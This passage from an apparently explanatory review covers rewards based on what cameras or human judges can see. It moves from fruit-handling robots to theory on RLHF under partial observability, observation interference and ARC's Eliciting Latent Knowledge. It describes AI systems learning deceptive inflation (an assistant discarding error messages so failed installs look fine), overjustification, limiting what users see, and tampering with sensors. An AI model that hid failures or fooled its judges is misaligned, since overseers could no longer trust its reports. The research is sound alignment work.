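To set a safety threshold for the gripper, the researchers also pressed other tomatoes until the fruit burst or visibly bruised. The force of pulling a tomato from the vine stayed well below that threshold, but some of the harvested tomatoes still developed bruises. A threshold based on immediate visible damage may therefore be too high to prevent damage that takes days to appear.

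If a bruised tomato is worth 0 and a sound one 1, a score of 0.91 per picked tomato would be calibrated for this gripper at its present motor current, but that current can be changed. Patel and colleagues chose 100 milliamperes because higher currents risked damaging the fruit and lower ones slowed the grasp. A robot that could adjust the current and was scored on how quickly it picked tomatoes could score higher by raising it.

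Comparing robot-picked fruit with hand-picked fruit makes it easier to tell what damage the robot caused. In *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*, Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues (2026) built a robot that picks apples with suction cups, twisting them off the branch. They inspected apples of one variety after a month in cold storage. Some had gone through the whole robotic process at one of two power settings. People had picked the rest by hand, and some of those had then gone through the robot's conveyors.

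| Picking method | Apples | Bruised | Punctured |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 173 | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| By hand, then through the conveyors | 188 | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| Robot at 60 percent of capacity | 188 | 4.9% | 19.1% |
| Robot at 95 percent of capacity | 198 | 2.4% | 11.8% |

The robot bruised more apples than people did, though still fewer than 5 percent. Without the hand-picked apples for comparison, all of the punctures would look like the robot's fault. Surprisingly, the robot did less damage at the higher setting, even though it was working faster. However, the difference in bruising was only about nine apples against five.

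Zhu and colleagues also graded freshly picked apples of other varieties from another state. Of these, 91 percent of the robot-picked apples were in the top grade, compared with 98 percent of those that people had picked and sent through the conveyors. Since nobody followed the same apples from harvest to storage, the two inspections don't show how much of the damage was invisible at first. Many of the punctures would presumably have been visible at harvest.

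Among the fresh apples, damage depended heavily on variety. The robot did as well as hand picking on EverCrisp apples, with 98 percent in the top grade. On Pink Lady apples, only 85 percent of the robot-picked fruit made the top grade, compared with 99 percent of the hand-picked fruit. An engineer who calibrated a camera score on EverCrisp would have overrated the robot's work on Pink Lady.

### What a camera can still tell about force

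Force often changes an object's shape, and a camera may be able to record the change. For a rounded fruit pressed by a nearly flat fingertip, Beveridge and Nayar use a standard formula for the area of contact. Solved for the force, it gives

F = 4E (A/π)^(3/2) / (3R),

where A is the contact area, R describes how curved the surfaces are, and E is the combined stiffness of the fruit and the fingertip. A scorer that could see A and R and knew E could calculate the force without any force sensor.

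But the force is proportional to the combined stiffness E, so if E is twice as high for one peach as for another, the same flattened patch means twice the force. A scorer that can't measure how firm the peach is therefore can't determine how hard the robot is squeezing. Even with touch sensors, Beveridge and Nayar's stiffness estimates had a correlation of only 0.65 with the true values. The fingers also hide most of the contact patch, and hard objects such as plastic connectors hardly flatten at all.

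Many touch sensors get around these problems by filming something else. The GelSight sensors in several of these experiments have a small camera behind a soft pad, which records how the pad deforms. The pad's stiffness is known and nothing blocks the camera's view. So a camera inside a sensor can record force even though a picture of the packing table doesn't show it.

A camera can also help before the robot touches anything. In *V2F*, Shami, Wali and colleagues (2026) predict how much pressure a date can take. They compressed about 500 normal, moistened and dried dates of three varieties to find the point at which the fruit's cells begin to break. They then trained a model to predict that limit from the date's measured size, its variety, its moisture state and the amount of compression the variety can usually recover from. The model explained about 70 percent of the variation in that limit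 for combinations of variety and moisture that it hadn't trained on.

That is a good result for fruit, but the picture doesn't supply all the information. In the robot tests, the Barhi and Sagai dates had nearly identical visible areas, but the model recommended 0.60 newtons for the Barhi and 0.30 for the Sagai. Most of that difference probably came from knowing the variety. A camera might learn to recognise varieties, but moisture could be harder to see.

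Shami and colleagues also checked for damage by using the camera to measure each date before the grasp and again after the date had time to recover. The lasting change was between 0.4 and 0.8 millimetres. The researchers saw no bruises, but they didn't cut the dates open to check inside. They conclude that the fruit stayed within its elastic range. However, a perfectly elastic date would return to its original size, so the remaining change could be slow recovery, measurement error or slight permanent damage.

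Their method predicts what force is safe, which is useful for controlling the gripper, but a score needs to reflect the force the robot actually used. If the gripper reliably follows the recommendation, the prediction may be enough, because the robot can't trade gentleness for speed. If training can change the force, someone still has to measure it.

### Does training on appearance make robots rougher?

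None of these studies trained a robot on a visual reward and then measured force, bruising or contamination. The TaRL experiments came close by training some robots with a visual reward, but Wu and colleagues recorded only whether the robots completed the task. The ViTaL experiments are the nearest match to the peach robot. They scored contact separately from the visual reward, but they used that reward only to pick the robot's actions from ten proposals at a time, never to change the policy.

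The claim that training for visible success increases hidden damage is therefore an inference from two findings in separate experiments. Beveridge and Nayar found that a rougher grip can lift fruit slightly more reliably, and Luo and colleagues found that training on a visual reward made wrong-drawer failures more common when those failures scored higher than the attempts they competed with. If a robot can vary its grip and rough lifts score slightly higher, the same process should make rough lifts more common, but nobody has yet shown this with real fruit.

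In some tasks, we should expect the opposite. When Xing and colleagues used only a camera to insert the 4-pin connector, the average peak force was 3.7 newtons in successful attempts but 13.6 newtons over all attempts. Since 40 percent succeeded, the peak force in failed attempts must have averaged about 20 newtons. A misaligned connector jams, so the robot pushes hard and fails. As with the eggs, rewarding visible success would discourage the most forceful attempts.

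With the 6-pin connector, force and failure weren't correlated. The peak force averaged 12.1 newtons in successful attempts and 12.2 newtons over all attempts, so a score for visible success would not have rewarded the robot for pushing less hard. Two connectors of similar design can thus differ in whether success indicates gentle handling, and it would be hard to tell for which one it does without a force sensor.

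A direct test wouldn't need much new equipment. Researchers could train a fruit-packing robot on a visual reward and record its grip force without including it in the score. They could then store fruit the robot packed before and after training, along with some packed by hand, and inspect it all for bruises a few days later. If the inference is right, grip force and bruising should rise with the visual score, unless too firm a grip also causes failures the camera can see.

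### Surfaces that look clean

A camera above a table can see stains, crumbs and streaks, which are useful clues because food residue can feed bacteria. But it can't see the bacteria themselves, which are typically a few thousandths of a millimetre long, so removing all the visible dirt may still leave harmful bacteria on the table.

Suppose a table has a food stain and a million bacteria on it, and the robot wipes away 99 percent of both. The stain may now be too faint to see, but 10,000 bacteria remain. A disinfectant that killed 99.999 percent of the million would leave 10. The two tables could look identical in a photograph. If enough warmth, moisture and food remained for the bacteria to double every 20 minutes, the wiped table would be back to a million in a little over two hours. On a dry table, most bacteria wouldn't multiply like that. (The numbers are made up, but the calculation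 shows why a surface can be almost free of dirt and still far from free of germs.)

Kitchen and hospital inspectors have two common ways to check whether a surface that looks clean is contaminated. In an ATP test, they swab the surface and add an enzyme that glows in the presence of adenosine triphosphate, a molecule that living cells use for energy. The result takes seconds, but food residue can also make the swab glow, and the test doesn't reliably detect viruses. In a culture, they let microbes from the swab grow and count the colonies. This usually takes a day or more and detects only microbes that grow under the conditions used. The two tests can give different results for the same table, so an engineer has to decide which kind of cleanliness the robot should achieve.

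The robot studies described above didn't use either test. In Yang and colleagues' whiteboard task, success meant erasing half of the marked area, and in the ViTaL experiments it meant removing the marks that the instruction named. Appearance is the right standard for a whiteboard, because people want the ink gone and the camera can see it. The experiments show that touch can help a robot keep an eraser pressed against a surface, but not that a robot with the same skill would disinfect a hospital table.

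Training for visible cleanliness could reduce or increase hidden contamination. Rubbing harder should remove more of both the stain and the bacteria. But many disinfectants have to stay wet on a surface for some minutes to work, and a wet table may look unfinished, so a robot rewarded for a dry, shiny table could learn to wipe the liquid off too soon. Without swabs from before and after training, we can't say which effect would be larger.

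As with the peaches, a video of the whole job gives better clues than a picture of the finished table. It can show whether the cloth reached every part of the surface, how long the disinfectant stayed wet and whether the robot changed the cloth.

But the recording has to start early enough. If the robot used the same cloth on a dirty sink an hour earlier, a complete video of the table being wiped won't show where the new bacteria came from. The packing robot has the same problem if its gripper touched a rotten peach before the current box arrived. A scorer checking for bruises mainly needs a record of what the robot did to this peach, but one checking for contamination may also need a record of everything the cloth or gripper has touched since its last cleaning.

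## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

A person who grades a robot from video grades what they think happened, including things the camera didn't record. Lang and colleagues work out what a system learns from such judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pairwise-comparison method used to train the 2017 grasping robot.

### From the judge's belief to the training score

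Let s now stand for everything that happened during an attempt, o for everything the judge saw of it, and G(s) for the attempt's true return. The *believed return* is the average of the true return under the judge's belief B(s | o):

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

If a sound peach is worth 1 and a bruised one −1, a judge who thinks 4 percent of packed peaches are bruised values each packed peach at 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92.

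When the judge compares two attempts, the model assumes that they prefer the one they saw as o to the one they saw as o′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k [V(o) − V(o′)])),

where a larger k means a more consistent judge. This is the formula from the 2017 method, with believed returns in place of the network's predicted totals. Real people don't choose this neatly. Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic, since they expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad.

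Standard RLHF treats the judge as someone who saw everything. From the odds of each choice, the learner can work out the difference between the two believed returns. With enough comparisons it therefore learns V for every attempt, up to a constant, and takes it for the true return. If each state produces exactly one observation, the learned return of an attempt is

G_obs(s) = V(O(s)).

J(π) is a policy's average true return, and J_obs(π) is its average learned return. Training maximises J_obs, which measures how good the policy's results look to the judge. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward network, also maximises J_obs.

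The learned return depends only on what the judge saw, so it is an observation-based reward, and a wiser judge can't always fix this. In one of the paper's examples, two outcomes look the same to the judge. The best action usually produces the better of the two, but occasionally leads to a third outcome that the judge can recognise. As with the gentle grip, training never singles out the best action, however the judge answers, because what the judge sees from it is a mixture of what two worse actions produce.

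### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of an attempt is how far the judge overrates it, and the *underestimation error* is how far the judge underrates it:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

The judge who values every packed peach at 0.92 overestimates a bruised one by 1.92 and underestimates a sound one by 0.08. Averaging these errors over everything a policy does gives the policy's average overestimation, Ē⁺(π), and average underestimation, Ē⁻(π).

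Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures of a policy relative to some reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and it looks better to the judge.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but its true return is lower.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the judge better informed. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends their whole weekly hour with an advisor proving how much work they did last week. The advisor learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

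The central theorem assumes that each state produces exactly one observation. Let π\* be a truly best policy that doesn't look best to the judge, and let π_obs be a policy that looks best but isn't truly best. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*.

The proof is short. An attempt can't be both overrated and underrated, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

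Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Switching from π\* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, which requires the overestimation error to rise or the underestimation error to fall. Because the policy looks better, a rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation. Because the policy is worse, a fall in underestimation is overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. A worse policy can look best only if the judge's error shifts in its favour by at least as much as the true return falls.

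The definitions and the proof don't depend on what the system wants or knows. Trial and error can produce the behaviour, as it did with the hand that hovered in front of the object. A system can even learn to hide problems it didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, some attempts begin in a bad state by chance, and training favours moves that leave the judge unsure how the attempt began. Lang and colleagues still use the word "deception", because they follow a definition based on "the systematic inducement of false beliefs". Other researchers reserve the word for intentional cases.

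A policy that misleads the judge isn't always a bad one, either. The best action may look even better than it is, so the judge overrates it and training still picks it. The definitions therefore depend on how a policy compares with a reference, not just on whether the judge is wrong.

### Hidden errors and needless logs

The paper's main examples involve an AI assistant that installs software while the judge sees only a log of messages. In one task, the assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 1 more point because the user dislikes it.

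If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Suppose the judge thinks these are equally likely, and CUDA installs correctly half the time.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Return as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure gives a total of −4. To the judge, a silent log is equally likely to mean a total of 1 or −5, which averages −2, so hiding a failure makes it look better by 2. Standard training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. To remove the incentive, the judge would have to assign a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure when the log is silent.

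But suspicion can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only 10 percent of the time, and the judge is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best choice is to stop, which is worth 1, but the judge values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly, so training favours it. In this example of overjustification, the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

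Standard training can't select stopping in this task, no matter how suspicious or trusting the judge is. An attempt with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better to the judge. But stopping is best whenever the chance of success is below one third.

In the other task, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only failures. The assistant can switch on a longer log that also records success, but the user doesn't want to read it. Suppose Python is worth 1, NumPy 5 more, a failure −1 and the long log −1, and NumPy has a 50 percent chance of installing successfully. Trying to install NumPy is then worth 3 on average with the default log and 2.5 with the long log, while stopping after Python is worth 1.

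A judge who is 90 percent sure that silence means success values a silent log at 5.5. Training then teaches the assistant to stop after Python, because that always produces a silent log. A judge who gives success only a 10 percent chance values the silent log at 1.5, so training favours the long log, which the judge correctly values at 2.5. Training switches between the two when the judge gives success a 30 percent chance. It never favours the quiet installation, however much the judge trusts silence, because that installation can fail visibly and stopping can't.

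Stopping under the trusting judge is clearly deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, because it removes the quiet installation's small underestimation error of 0.25 and is truly worse. The formal definition is therefore wider than the story about the student suggests, since the assistant hasn't proved anything to anyone.

### The same failures with peaches

The peach robot can fail in both ways too. In this illustration with made-up numbers, the judge sees only where each peach ended up and values every packed peach at 0.92. The gentle grip places 80 percent of the peaches, so it looks worth 0.74 per attempt but is actually worth 0.77. The firm grip places 99 percent, so it looks worth 0.91 but is actually worth only 0.20. Switching to the firm grip raises the average overestimation error from 0.03 to 0.76, which is deceptive inflation.

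A different judge suspects that 30 percent of packed peaches are bruised, and so values each packed peach at 0.4. The robot can also pack gently while holding each peach up to the camera to show how lightly its fingers press. The delay lowers the value of each packed peach by 0.1. After seeing the display, the judge correctly expects only 2 percent of those peaches to be bruised, so packing with the display looks worth 0.8 × (0.96 − 0.1) = 0.69, which is its true value. Ordinary gentle packing looks worth only 0.32 and the firm grip 0.40, so training favours the display. This is overjustification, because gentle packing without the display is actually worth 0.77.

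The suspicious judge still gets a much better robot than the trusting one, but only because the display lets the robot show that its grip is gentle. Without the display, the firm grip would again look best.

### What the choices can't reveal

In all these examples, the learner wrongly assumes that the judge saw everything. Lang and colleagues also ask what a learner could find out if it knew the judge's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. They prove that it could still determine the returns only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*. A return function G̃ fits all the judge's choices exactly when

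G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The constant c is harmless because it adds the same amount to every policy. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- B turns the returns of everything that could happen into believed returns for everything the judge could see. Its *kernel*, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the judge's belief, whatever the judge sees. Such a change never affects a choice.
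- Γ turns a reward for single states into a return for whole attempts by adding up the rewards along the way. Its *image*, im Γ, contains every return function that some state reward can produce.
- The intersection, ker B ∩ im Γ, contains the changes that belong to both sets. They come from a change in the state rewards, but no comparison can detect them.

The CUDA task has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. Suppose the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely. If we add 100 to the value of success with errors hidden and subtract 100 from the value of success with normal logging, the judge's average doesn't change. The judge therefore makes the same choices, but hiding errors is now the best policy by a wide margin. The learner can't work out which values the user has, however much data it gets.

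In the NumPy task, the only unclear log is the silent one after Python is installed, which may mean stopping or a quiet success. The learner can resolve this ambiguity by working out the value of stopping from attempts the judge sees clearly. Doing nothing is worth 0 and failing at once is worth −1, so a failure lowers the value by 1. Installing Python and then failing visibly is worth 0, so installing Python and then stopping must be worth 1. If the trusting judge values the silent log at 5.5, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5, so a quiet success must be worth x = 6.

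This works because the return is a sum of rewards for individual states, and the same states appear in several attempts. Delays can help in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, two states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, which is enough to work out their separate values.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated judge. They fitted rewards to the judge's exact choice probabilities, once under the standard assumption and once accounting for the judge's limited view, then computed the best policy for each reward.

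| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Truly best | Standard training | Training that models the judge's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, normal log | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install, normal log | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
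| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install quietly | Install, long log | Install quietly |

Modelling the judge's view produced the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard training produced it in none. The two NumPy results follow from the theorem. The paper attributes the CUDA success to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the learner could just as well have settled on a different reward.

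In practice, nobody would know the judge's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. If ambiguity remains, even modelling the judge correctly can make the resulting policy worse. The paper gives an example in which some of the return functions that fit the judge's choices lead to worse policies than standard training does.

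These results are consistent with the finding that, for some tasks, no score computed from images is adequate. The learner in this theory has access to the full state, so the reward it recovers can depend on things the judge never saw, such as whether the assistant discarded errors. A robot handling peaches might learn from people's choices that they hate bruises, but to use that knowledge in training, it would still need a force reading or other evidence of which peaches it had bruised.

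A judge who knows the policy and reasons perfectly would avoid the problem. If the judge knows that the assistant always tries to install CUDA with errors hidden, they would know that a silent log means the installation failed, which is worth −5. They would then value the policy at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is its true value. In general, a perfect reasoner's estimates after seeing the evidence average out to their estimate before seeing it. But the judge would have to know how likely the policy is to take each action in every situation, and what each action leads to. They would also have to relearn this whenever training changed the policy.

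### Modelling what people believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in *features*, such as "in the box" or "bruised". People don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a packing table, and no engineer could write such a belief down. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the judge likes it. The judge does the same sum with the strengths they believe the features have.

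Information about what the judge believes can help a learner make better use of mistaken praise. Suppose a judge approves of the 2017 robot because they believe its hand is holding the object, when it is only hovering. Standard training treats the approval as a reward for hovering. A learner with information about the judge's belief could instead credit the approval to grasping, and reward grasping from then on.

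Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the person's feedback, together with the model, leaves no ambiguity about the return. This holds in particular when the beliefs that different observations produce cover, in combination, every mix of features that can occur. A judge who sees only neat boxes and peaches on the table doesn't provide that coverage, as the "bruised" feature never varies separately from "in the box". Adding one video of an openly squashed peach would be enough. If the judge values a packed peach that looks fine at 0.92, believing that 4 percent of such peaches are bruised, and the squashed one at −1, the two equations

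w₁ + 0.04 w₂ = 0.92 and w₁ + w₂ = −1

give w₁ = 1 for being in the box and w₂ = −2 for a bruise. The learner has found the value of a hidden bruise from a visible one. This assumes that the judge cares equally about both, which may be false if ugly fruit bothers them more than soft fruit.

The engineer doesn't need to know the person's exact features. A model that *covers* the true one can replace it if it is also complete. A model covers the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. This holds if a linear formula translates the model's features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs. In a preliminary proposal that they didn't test, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. A large set of features is more likely to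 cover the person's, but making the model complete should also take more varied observations.

Li and colleagues object to earlier belief modelling because it requires someone to specify the beliefs by hand, which doesn't extend to open-ended tasks. Using foundation models might overcome this limitation if their features match what judges believe.

Even a good model of what judges think has happened may leave out their mistakes about what will happen next. *RLHS* (2025) separates mistaken beliefs about what has happened from mistaken predictions. An inspector might know exactly how hard the robot squeezed a peach and still not expect it to rot by Friday.

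### When a helpful assistant limits what a person sees

The assistant that hides CUDA errors is maximizing a flawed reward. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant with exactly the user's goals may also have reason to hide something. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In the paper's version, each may also see only part of the world.

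An assistant that gains from the user's decisions, rather than from the user's approval, often has reason to let the user see more. In one example, an installation works half the time and logging is off by default. The user can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the user should skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, the user can run it only when the installation worked, for an average gain of 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on.

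*Observation interference* means taking an action that gives the person less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons a well-meaning assistant might do this.

The assistant may know something that it can't tell the person directly. Suppose a user is choosing a CUDA version from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software. The best it can do is remove the incompatible ones. Similarly, a robot that can feel softness might cover the soft peaches before a customer picks one.

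The assistant may also have a reason to learn what the person prefers. It could make two similar computers look very different, because the person's choice between them will help it with later decisions.

Finally, a person may choose better with less information. Suppose a user must pick between two settings, where the worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values. A short summary identifies only the better setting, so the user values it at 4. Suppose also that the user follows the same kind of choice formula as the judges above and is less reliable when the options seem close. With the summary, they pick correctly 98 percent of the time. With the manual, they pick correctly 73 percent of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7. The user gets an average value of 3.93 with the summary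 and 3.86 with the manual.

Often the assistant doesn't need to interfere. If it has no private information, or can send the person messages freely, at least one best pair of strategies for the two of them involves no such hiding. If messages can go in both directions, the assistant doesn't need trick questions to learn preferences either. Both results assume that the person follows their half of a best pair, so they don't cover the unreliable user with the manual. Emmons and colleagues also warn that real communication takes time and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

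Whether the filtered list counts as hiding information depends on what the user knows. If they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the short list than from the full one. The paper uses the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though perhaps less certain ones. So an engineer who finds that a system hides things can't conclude from that alone that it has the wrong goal.

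### Experiments with real judges

Most evidence for this theory comes from simulated judges or automatic scores. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, training language models on results alone, without checking their methods, sometimes raised the rate of hidden rule-breaking to nearly 100 percent. Fewer tests have used people with a limited view of a robot.

de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, changed the judges' view while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. In a simulation, a wheeled robot drove around obstacles and past a standing person. Each of 31 participants compared the same 25 pairs of routes three times: in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's position. Their choices in any two views agreed only 67 to 69 percent of the time, where random answers would agree 50 percent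 of the time.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, but nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view, so the amount is unknown. If participants picked their usual favourite 80 percent of the time regardless of the view, their choices in two views would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time.

The disagreements followed a pattern, though the researchers didn't test it for statistical significance. People tended to prefer shorter, straighter routes in the videos, but in virtual reality they were more willing to accept a detour that kept the robot away from the person. The video from above showed the robot's position, so viewers could probably tell how close it came to the person, but they may not have had a sense of what it is like to have a robot pass that close.

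The researchers then trained a policy on the choices from each view. The robot's average closest distance to the person was 1.33 metres with feedback from virtual reality, 1.28 metres with the video from the person's position and 1.20 metres with the video from above. It was 1.25 metres without any human feedback, so only the feedback from above brought the robot closer. The learned preferences made up only 20 percent of the training reward, and differences this small could partly reflect chance in training. The study had no independent measure of which route was best, so it can't show which view led to overestimation.

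Giving judges more information doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations of a simulated robot, with each clip's true total reward displayed above it as a reference for unclear cases. When the clip with the higher reward looked clumsy or indirect, most of the volunteers still chose the other one. They may have cared about graceful movement, which the reward formula didn't measure.

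The ambiguity theorem also assumes that choices reliably reflect what the judge believes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences between pieces of text by secretly swapping their choices. People failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. In a separate experiment with reward models, Wu had to corrupt between one sixth and one third of the labels to halve the reward signal. The models' accuracy at comparing pairs hardly changed, so an engineer relying on it would have missed the damage.

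## Sensor tampering and eliciting latent knowledge

In measurement tampering, the system's own action breaks the link between the sensor and the world. The software assistant did this when it hid its error messages, because the log would have shown the failed installation if the assistant had left the logging alone. The robot that bruised the peaches did not tamper with its camera, which can't see a bruise under the skin whatever the robot does.

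We can tell the two apart by asking whether a different outcome would have changed the picture if the robot had done everything the same. A hidden bruise would not have changed it, and that holds for any other way of packing. If the robot has taped a photograph of a full box over the lens, the picture would also be the same whether the real box was full or empty, but after ordinary packing an empty box would have looked empty.

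A robot can also accidentally break the link between the picture and where the peach landed, for example if its arm happens to stop in front of the lens. A scorer that gives no points for a blocked view isn't misled. If the scorer does give points, training will make blocking more common, whatever the robot intended. An engineer who has another way to tell where the peach landed can compare how often the arm blocks the view when the peach lands in the box and when it falls. The blocking is noise if the rate is 5 percent in both cases and stays there during training, but if it is 5 percent for successes and 60 percent for failures, the robot has learned to hide its failures.

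A robot that lays a peach with its damaged side down is harder to classify, because the camera accurately records what is in front of it. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) offers a way to classify it by modeling each quantity as a true value with a separate reading. A measurement anomaly, such as the taped photograph, changes only the reading and leaves the true value and its effects unchanged. Turning the peach changes its actual position, so a customer who opened the box would also see the good side. A camera underneath would therefore reveal the damage, and the camera above could still be trusted.

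*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses "tampering" more widely. In some of its examples, a decoy is put in front of the sensor, and the sensor itself is left alone. In this wider sense, turning the peach is also tampering, because the robot made the picture look good without making the outcome good. The wider sense suits research on detection, where the question is mostly why a picture looks good.

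### The vault and the diamond

The standard thought experiment about tampering comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A diamond is kept in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and devices for stopping robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate all the devices, so an AI system operates them.

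The system uses a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model can learn to imitate their judgements. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best. Many of these sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow.

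This is an observation-based reward applied to predicted observations, so the search may find a plan in which someone swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera while the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

The predictor, however, has accurately predicted what the camera will show after the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that it could hardly make this prediction without representing, somewhere in its computation, that the tampering will happen. That representation is latent knowledge, and the problem they pose is how to get the model to report it.

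*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes adding a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were truthful, the owner could reject a plan that tampered with the camera without understanding how the tampering worked.

Nobody can supply correct answers for situations that fool people, so the simplest method is to train the reporter only on situations that people understand. For example, a weak AI system might run the vault and sometimes tamper with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer truthfully in these cases will still do so when the tampering is too subtle for people to see.

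### Two reporters that fit the same data

To show how this could fail, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person's net has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

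One possible reporter is a *direct translator*, which searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and converts the result into the person's terms. Another is a *human simulator*, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and predicts what a person who saw them would believe.

| Situation | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
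| Diamond safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, obvious tampering | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, labellers fooled | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
| Diamond stolen after training, nobody can tell | None | Stolen | Safe |

If the labellers make no mistakes, the training data contain only the first two situations, and both reporters answer every question correctly. The data therefore give no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they give the human simulator a lower training error. If tampering fooled the labellers in 10 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator would match 990 labels and the human simulator would match all 1,000.

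The same happens if an engineer trains a reporter to say whether a peach is bruised, using sound peaches and visibly squashed ones. A human simulator, which has learned to predict what the judge believes, gets every training case right but answers "not bruised" for any peach that looks fine. Standard training on human feedback teaches much the same thing. If the robot then chooses its plans based on the reporter's answers, it benefits from fooling people, just as it did without a reporter.

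### Why more cameras don't settle the worst case

The owner could install more cameras, perhaps watching one another, and ask people to look harder. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think having many independent sensors is sensible, but they aren't satisfied with relying on them. The sensors may be enough for years and then fail once the system is capable enough to find plans that get around them. The researchers want a training method that would work however capable the system is. They also think it is needlessly dangerous for an owner to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

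The table suggests why adding cameras doesn't change the basic problem. With 20 cameras, the predictor predicts 20 videos and the search favours plans that look good in all of them. The human simulator works out what a person watching all 20 would believe. It will be right more often, because fewer plans can fool that person, but it still gives the same answers as the direct translator in situations that people understand.

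This argument concerns the worst case, and a peach-packing plant may need only a second camera. In ARC's method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation in which it fails. One such situation is enough to reject the strategy, even if it would rarely arise in practice. ARC chose this standard because it fears that methods that work on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find new ones. A rejected strategy may still be useful for a robot whose plans people can mostly follow.

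### Better labels and simpler reporters

One way to separate the reporters is to get correct labels for situations that fool people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider having a person operate the vault, try to mislead the people watching, and then label the results. The operator knows what really happened, so a reporter that imitates the watchers will make mistakes in training.

But the reporter could imitate a more thorough watcher. Suppose the vault has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses one, while a watcher checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates a person checking all 100 would match the operator's labels. It would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

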